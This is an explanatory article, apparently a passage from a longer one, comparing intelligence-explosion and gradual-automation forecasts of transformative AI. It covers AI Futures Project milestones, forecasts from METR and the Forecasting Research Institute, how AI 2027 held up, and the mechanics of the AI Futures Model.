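# Why intelligence-explosion forecasts give earlier dates than gradual-automation forecasts

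## Two accounts of how AI transforms the world

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from two accounts of how the change would happen. Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Others expect gradual automation, in which AI enters the economy task by task over years or decades. Those who expect an explosion usually give earlier dates. The split partly follows profession. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the typical believer in a fast transition as someone with a background in mathematics, physics, philosophy or computer science, and the typical believer in a slower one as an economist.

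### The laboratory first, the world afterwards

In the explosion account, the decisive event happens inside a few AI companies. Their staff already use AI to write code, build tests and set up experiments. As the systems improve, they take over the work of junior engineers, then of senior engineers, and eventually of the researchers who decide what to try next. A company can then run AI researchers on its own computing hardware. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI. Existing data centres could do the work of millions of competent engineers if the models were good enough. In the loop called recursive self-improvement, this larger workforce finds better training methods, which produce AI that is smarter and cheaper to run, so the next round of research starts with more and better researchers.

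People take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously because software progress alone could greatly expand the AI workforce. Each year, better software has let companies run over three times as many AI models on the same chips as the year before. If automated research packed three years of that progress into one, ten million AI workers would become about 270 million in twelve months (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) without any new chips, and they would also be more capable.

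Daily life could look much the same while this goes on. The wider world changes later, when the companies put the new AI workforce to work on chip-making, robotics, science and office work. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on when AI can do AI research, and very little on what hospitals or ministries do in the meantime.

### One task at a time

Gradual automation has no such decisive event. The work of a hospital or a bank consists of many tasks, and AI becomes able to do them at different times. Each task that AI takes over makes the whole cheaper or faster, but only up to a point. If a process has ten steps of equal length and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the process runs ten times as fast, and improving those nine steps further cannot speed it up any more. The remaining step is a bottleneck task, which economists call a weak link. It might be a clinical trial, a building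 permit, or a machine that somebody has to assemble. How fast the world changes depends on how quickly people can shorten or bypass such steps.

Growth can still feed on itself under gradual automation. Firms spend their earnings from AI on chips, and the extra computing power lets AI do more tasks, which earn more money. Forecasts differ on how fast this happens. With the default settings of GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, world output doubles within five years of AI becoming able to do a tenth of economically important tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, expect the change to take decades. "Gradual" therefore covers a wide range of speeds, including some that would feel sudden to people at the time.

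### From Good's argument to a dispute about speed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the explosion account its name and its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He guessed well that it would rest on "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The novelist and mathematician Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes that prediction and endorses the argument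 behind it.

Good's premises don't specify how much better the second machine would be than the first, or how long it would take to build. If each generation brings a smaller improvement for the same effort, the process could stall. Later writers have mostly argued about these questions. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a single project to race ahead of everyone else, while the economist Robin Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms. Yudkowsky later argued for a fast takeoff in more detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow one.

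The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. In a slow takeoff, moderately capable AI speeds up research and raises output before the decisive systems exist. By any given date before then, the world has changed more than it would have in a fast takeoff, where little happens until those systems arrive.

Economists instead started with models of automation that treat production as a set of tasks, with machines taking over a growing share of them. Tom Davidson applied the same idea to AI research itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes his Full Takeoff Model, which splits software and hardware research into many tasks. The forecaster estimates how much more AI progress is needed to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Since then, intelligence-explosion and gradual-automation forecasts have used much of the same mathematics but reached different conclusions.

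### Measures and milestones

Forecasters need a measure of AI progress to put dates on either account. They usually use effective compute, the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power, effective compute triples without any new hardware. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training computing power grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and software efficiency by a factor of about 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of roughly 13 a year.

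Effective compute is a less reliable scale than such figures suggest. Measuring how much more efficient software has become requires deciding what counts as equal performance, so every estimate of effective compute depends on a choice of test. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge this and add that the idea of one number for training computation that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". They still use effective compute inside their model, but now display results on a capabilities index by default.

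Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human workers. An engineer who finishes in one day what used to take two has an uplift of 2. AI progress as a whole usually speeds up by less, because research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time. Suppose coding fills 40% of a project's schedule and AI makes coding five times as fast. The project still takes 68% as long as before, so it has sped up by a factor of about 1.5. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, and the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from the objection that the work AI doesn't speed up will hold back an intelligence explosion.

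Faster AI progress can easily be confused with higher staff productivity. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, and they stress that this is a much bigger deal than staff being 1.7 times as productive.

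The time horizon also comes from METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it, and they come from tasks with checkable answers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

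Takeoff is the period between AI automating AI research and AI far surpassing humans. Few people now think it could happen overnight, a possibility early writers considered, because training a model takes months. But a takeoff of less than a year is still a real possibility in several forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, divides takeoff into milestones.

An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. At that point, people still contribute research taste, which means setting directions, choosing which experiments should get scarce computing power, and learning the right thing from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has research taste too, so a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

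It is an open question how far apart these two milestones are, but there is some reason to expect a gap. METR asked models that are strong at coding to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

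Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. AI Futures Project specifies that such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, reached when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

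These milestones all describe what AI could do rather than what employers have done with it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could exist for some time while people still held most of the jobs it could do, so its arrival and the transformation of the economy are separate events with separate dates.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI, each running at a different speed. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better equipment for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do the work of producing chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. The estimates below are Forethought's, and it warns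 that they are very rough.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | about 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | about 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

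Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design along the way pushes factories past that threshold. Whether software passes it depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and nobody knows that with confidence. The quickest loop in the table is therefore also the one least certain to sustain itself. A forecaster who expects the software loop to sustain itself can predict superintelligence within months of automated research. One who doubts it has to assume that progress will depend on building chips and factories, a slower route that 80,000 Hours estimates would take five to twenty years.

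The loops also differ in how much of the wider economy they need. A software explosion could happen inside one company with the chips it already owns. An explosion that depends on chip production needs mines, power stations and construction crews in many countries, so this version of the explosion account looks much like the gradual one.

### Where the two accounts overlap

Forethought includes such a case among the scenarios it finds plausible. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once the whole industrial chain runs on AI, because software and chip design are not enough by themselves. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops drive progress later, slowly at first.

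Both accounts can also be true at once, in different areas. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, which clearly fits the explosion account. But they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive, and they expect human decisions and institutional schedules to lag behind. They compare the effect to a century in which technology advanced as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Someone could agree with them, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher next year, and still expect hospitals to change little for a good while afterward.

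People still disagree about how much progress in the laboratories would speed up change elsewhere. Those who expect a fast transition argue that earlier technologies spread slowly because firms had to reorganise around them, whereas an AI worker could step into an existing job. This argument is persuasive for work done entirely at a computer. It is much less persuasive where the slow step is running a trial, building a factory or passing a law. In those cases, the speed of change depends on whether very capable AI could shorten that step.

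Seven assumptions do most of the work in setting a date:

- which milestone the forecaster dates, since an Automated Coder would come well before an economy that AI has remade;
- how much AI speeds up AI research now, and how quickly that figure is rising;
- whether faster research leads to still faster research, or diminishing returns eat up the gain;
- how fast computing power grows, because experiments and AI workers both need it;
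- which tasks resist automation, and how far cheap AI labour can make up for them;
- how quickly organisations adopt systems that already work;
- how fast biology can move, for any forecast that includes new medicines or longer lives.

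## The dates forecasters give and the milestones they refer to

By the end of 2026, published forecasts for transformative AI ranged from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are dating different events. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by AI "timelines", including the development of a system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, some effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

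### AI 2027 and its authors' later dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) gave the best-known early date. In its scenario, a fictional company automates coding and goes on to build superintelligence, all during 2027. The authors said in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 to be the year they expected.

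A forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Superintelligence could arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive before today, so the distribution has a long late tail and the median usually falls after the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the year people quote, but the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that superintelligence will arrive later. The median is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029.

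Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave such a skewed forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2011. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across the range of mental work. Legg's most likely year was 2025 and his average was 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

The AI 2027 team's forecasts have been much less steady, and at first their dates moved later. Eli Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model. When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

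AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either forecaster expected, and both now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year.

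Kokotajlo's August revision was small. He gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog noticed that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. Kokotajlo's model forecast from August had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

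These forecasts have shifted enough that there is reason to treat each date as the middle of a wide range. Mowshowitz thinks much of the November revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people now overreact by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Forecasts from outside the group

Thomas Kwa built a much simpler model with deliberately conservative assumptions in February 2026, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa also says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

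Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he expected it in three to five years, and by October in two to three, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). The latest date in his range moved from about 2031 to about 2029. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is a demanding standard. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for such a system.

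Other people use the term without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade that prediction. The missing definition matters because Benaich grades his own predictions. Of the ten from the previous year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

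Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind within a few months, after AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics. He came to think that much of AI research is similar work, because both involve persistent search with results that a machine can check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, said in an interview for Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three.

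Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, one of the forecasters with later dates, gives a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In April 2025 he told Patel 2045 or later, so his forecast has probably moved earlier too, though by much less than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast decades without naming a year, which makes their forecast hard to revise or grade.

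The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median year for AGI is 2050.

The table lists the forecasts roughly in the order in which the milestones would arrive.

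| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | 2027 (mode) | A scenario; the authors' medians were later |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | December 2025; April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029; then mid-2028 (medians) | Unclear whether a slowdown counts |
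| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025; April 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032; then mid-2030 (medians) | Unclear whether a slowdown counts |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
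| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow development |
| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | 2032 (median) | Computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
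| Legg | 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | None stated |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None stated |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
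| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (median) | If it happens before 2100, which they think 80% likely |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) | None stated |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Decades; no year given | None stated |

### How much of the gap comes from the milestone

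Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil expects full automation in 2040. Most of this thirteen-year gap exists because the dates refer to different events. When Patel brought them together, both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said over 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that either probability would justify serious preparation.

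The same forecaster can give dates years apart for different milestones. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for an Automated Coder and January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A journalist could have reported either date as the year he expected AI to take over, so two reports of his forecast could have differed by about three years.

People disagree about how far apart the milestones are. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, and that this evidence can't show how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People with long timelines usually doubt that step. They think AI would need data from fields such as law, medicine and management, and that automated AI researchers couldn't generate it inside a data centre. If they are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher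 could arrive in 2027 without moving the later dates much. Tadepalli seems correct about METR's evidence. Lifland and colleagues allow for some doubt about the step, since they are less confident about Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 than about a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Differences in milestones don't explain the whole gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Their AGI requires less ability than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet Lifland and colleagues give the latter at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The experts answered in April and May, before most of the results that led other forecasters to revise their forecasts in the autumn, and their question included extra conditions. But these two differences seem unlikely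 to explain a gap of more than a decade.

### Expert surveys and the wording of questions

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture a surgeon or a nursery teacher, while "task" made them picture something small and well defined. A survey date that can shift this much with the wording of the question can't support a precise forecast.

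The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid such problems with a detailed definition. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every occupation that isn't mainly physical, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically valuable non-physical tasks. Panelists estimated when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. An AI company could have a system like this well before it was on sale, affordable and generally recognised, so the question leads to a later date than one about ability alone.

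The median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave a 20% chance that it doesn't, and including that chance puts their overall median between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

A list of options can also push answers the other way. The institute asked panelists to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it. Someone who expected much less progress by 2030 would have had no suitable option. The objection looks fair, because the median panelist doesn't expect AGI until around the middle of the century.

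Averages also don't show how much the forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A smaller study suggests where forecasters disagree. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. They asked whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. Their answers were much closer,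 at 20.5% and 18%.

The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on the consequences for society. The researchers asked about events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every such event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally thought such an acceleration would imply AGI, and that AGI would imply huge changes in energy use, while the superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. The study had only eighteen participants, so the percentages are imprecise. But the pattern fits the wider dispute, in which evidence about AI research can bring forecasters closer on how fast AI will improve without bringing them closer on when the world will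 change.

### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

Several of the earliest forecasts depend on a condition that headlines often omit. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

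To convert a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development, and there is a 25% chance that companies or governments slow it enough to prevent arrival that year. The overall chance is then 45% (0.75 × 60%), which is below half even though the view of the technology hasn't changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's question did not assume there would be no slowdown, so its panelists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might delay AGI.

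AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The ten-year delay is entirely political, so the match with Erdil's median date for full automation is a coincidence.

The economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. In this scenario, AI transforms the economy years before anyone builds superintelligence, which reverses the order in most intelligence-explosion forecasts.

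### How the forecasts have held up

AI 2027 made many numerical predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group's estimate had risen to roughly 70–90%. The range is wide because the result depends on which measures are included and how they are averaged. In February, for example, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

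AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the company was earning about $20 billion. Its authors also acknowledge several errors on matters outside the technology. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least on the survey measure they had chosen. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, as it does in the scenario, and American companies had not reached the level of security that the authors expected by mid-2026.

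Uplift, the measure most central to the scenario, was the furthest behind. In the first grading it was only about 17% of the predicted level, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. Strong scores on other measures, such as data-centre construction, kept the average up. By November, uplift appeared to be ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI is speeding up research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. A single figure for the scenario's "pace" would have been a poor guide to uplift at either time.

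Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

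The forecasts were most wrong about open problems in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Murphy and colleagues' experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040.

This record is a good reason to discount the panels' later dates for what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to discount late dates for its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

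## How self-improvement models calculate a date

The AI Futures Project publishes the model behind its dates and lets anyone change the inputs, which makes the dates unusually easy to examine. The group acknowledges that only some inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Some guesses barely affect the date, while others can move it by decades.

### The calculation behind AI 2027

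The forecasts published with the April 2025 scenario included one for when coding would be automated and another for when the takeoff would follow. The coding forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. A company with a superhuman coder could run thirty times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler version of the forecast extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length such a system would seem to need, then moved the date earlier because AI would speed up research in the meantime. With middle values for the inputs, it gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time.

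*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more training computing power, then calculates how much AI would shorten that time.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Median date at end of step |
|---|---|---|---|
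| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | July 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI vastly better at research than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 |

In the first step, the speed-up rises from 5 to 25, with a typical value of about 11, so four years of human work takes about four months. The speed-up starts at only 5, even though the AI makes coding about a hundred times as fast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the rest of the research work to become a bottleneck.

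The human-only times were extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and dividing by 250 doesn't reduce the relative uncertainty. The resulting 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

The scenario's year predates this calculation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. The coding and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mostly set out the group's reasoning. The calculation therefore gave the year 2027 less support than readers might suppose, so a mistake in it also did less damage to the scenario than critics might think.

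### Inside the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the coding and takeoff forecasts with one model that runs from today's AI to superintelligence. It represents a leading AI company that divides its computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. The inputs include yearly projections of the company's computing power and research staff. The model uses these to calculate repeatedly how capable the company's AI is, how much that AI helps with research, and how much the research improves the AI.

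As effective compute grows, AI can do a rising share of the company's coding tasks. The share climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Faster work on one task makes up for little of the delay on another, so the tasks that AI does worst limit overall progress. Extra coders also get in one another's way, so in the model, a hundred times as much coding labour makes coding only about ten times as fast.

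Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but experiments also need chips. The modellers are very unsure how much the shortage of chips would limit research. They estimate that with unlimited coding labour, research would go between 2 and about 200 times as fast (90% range).

In the model, research taste is how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. By default, the best researchers get 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces any human whose taste is worse. At first it replaces only the weakest researchers, so the company's average taste barely rises. Once AI overtakes the best researchers, the average rises as fast as AI's own taste.

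The model multiplies the rate of experiments by taste to get research effort. Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, according to this rule:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, constant research effort would improve software efficiency at a constant rate. Because β is above zero, the company has to keep increasing its effort to maintain that rate. The new software efficiency, multiplied by training computing power, gives higher effective compute. The AI then codes better and chooses better experiments, and the calculation repeats.

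These equations apply throughout, but different parts matter at different times. Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI helps mostly by coding. The wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher then depends on how good AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. After that, the company has more coding labour than it can use with its chips, and most further gains come from better taste.

Those gains speed up if AI's taste improves faster than further progress gets harder. With Lifland's median settings from December, each doubling of software efficiency improves AI's taste by about 19% but makes further progress about 24% harder. If only taste is improving, each doubling of AI's research speed-up therefore takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the runs, however, taste improves fast enough that the doublings get faster. In the other runs, growing supplies of chips can still get the company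 to superintelligence fairly quickly.

The December version made the fastest takeoffs too fast because it assumed that discovering a better algorithm immediately improved the AI doing the research. In reality, a company has to train a new model to get most of that benefit. If automated researchers make an important discovery every month and training takes three months, the AI that makes the second and third discoveries is no better than the AI that made the first, and all three improvements arrive together in the next model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat and made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, suspected that the model still lacked similar delays, so he imposed a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

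Each run uses a different set of values from the ranges that a forecaster considers plausible, so many runs together give a spread of dates. The forecaster then adjusts that spread by hand. With Halstead's ranges, the August model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. In December, Lifland's adjusted median was more than a year later than the model's, partly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

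With median settings, the December model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old method's January 2027. Corrections to the method caused most of this delay, with new evidence about AI's abilities contributing little. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old method had left out diminishing returns, so doubling research speed doubled the pace of progress indefinitely. It had also overestimated AI's effect on research speed in the intervening years, partly because of a bug. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, as did including computing power for experiments as an input, which the old method had omitted. Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons, added roughly another year.

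### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

To calculate a date with the model, forecasters must first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They can't measure this because no such system exists yet, so they take a quantity they can observe today and extrapolate it to the level they expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Until August 2026 they used only the time horizon. They now also use coding uplift and company revenue, and each forecaster chooses how to weight the three.

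The time horizon's main attraction is that METR has measured it for many models. In April 2026, AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence. But it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an 80%-reliability horizon of one month would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. Measuring long horizons is also expensive, because METR has to build longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them.

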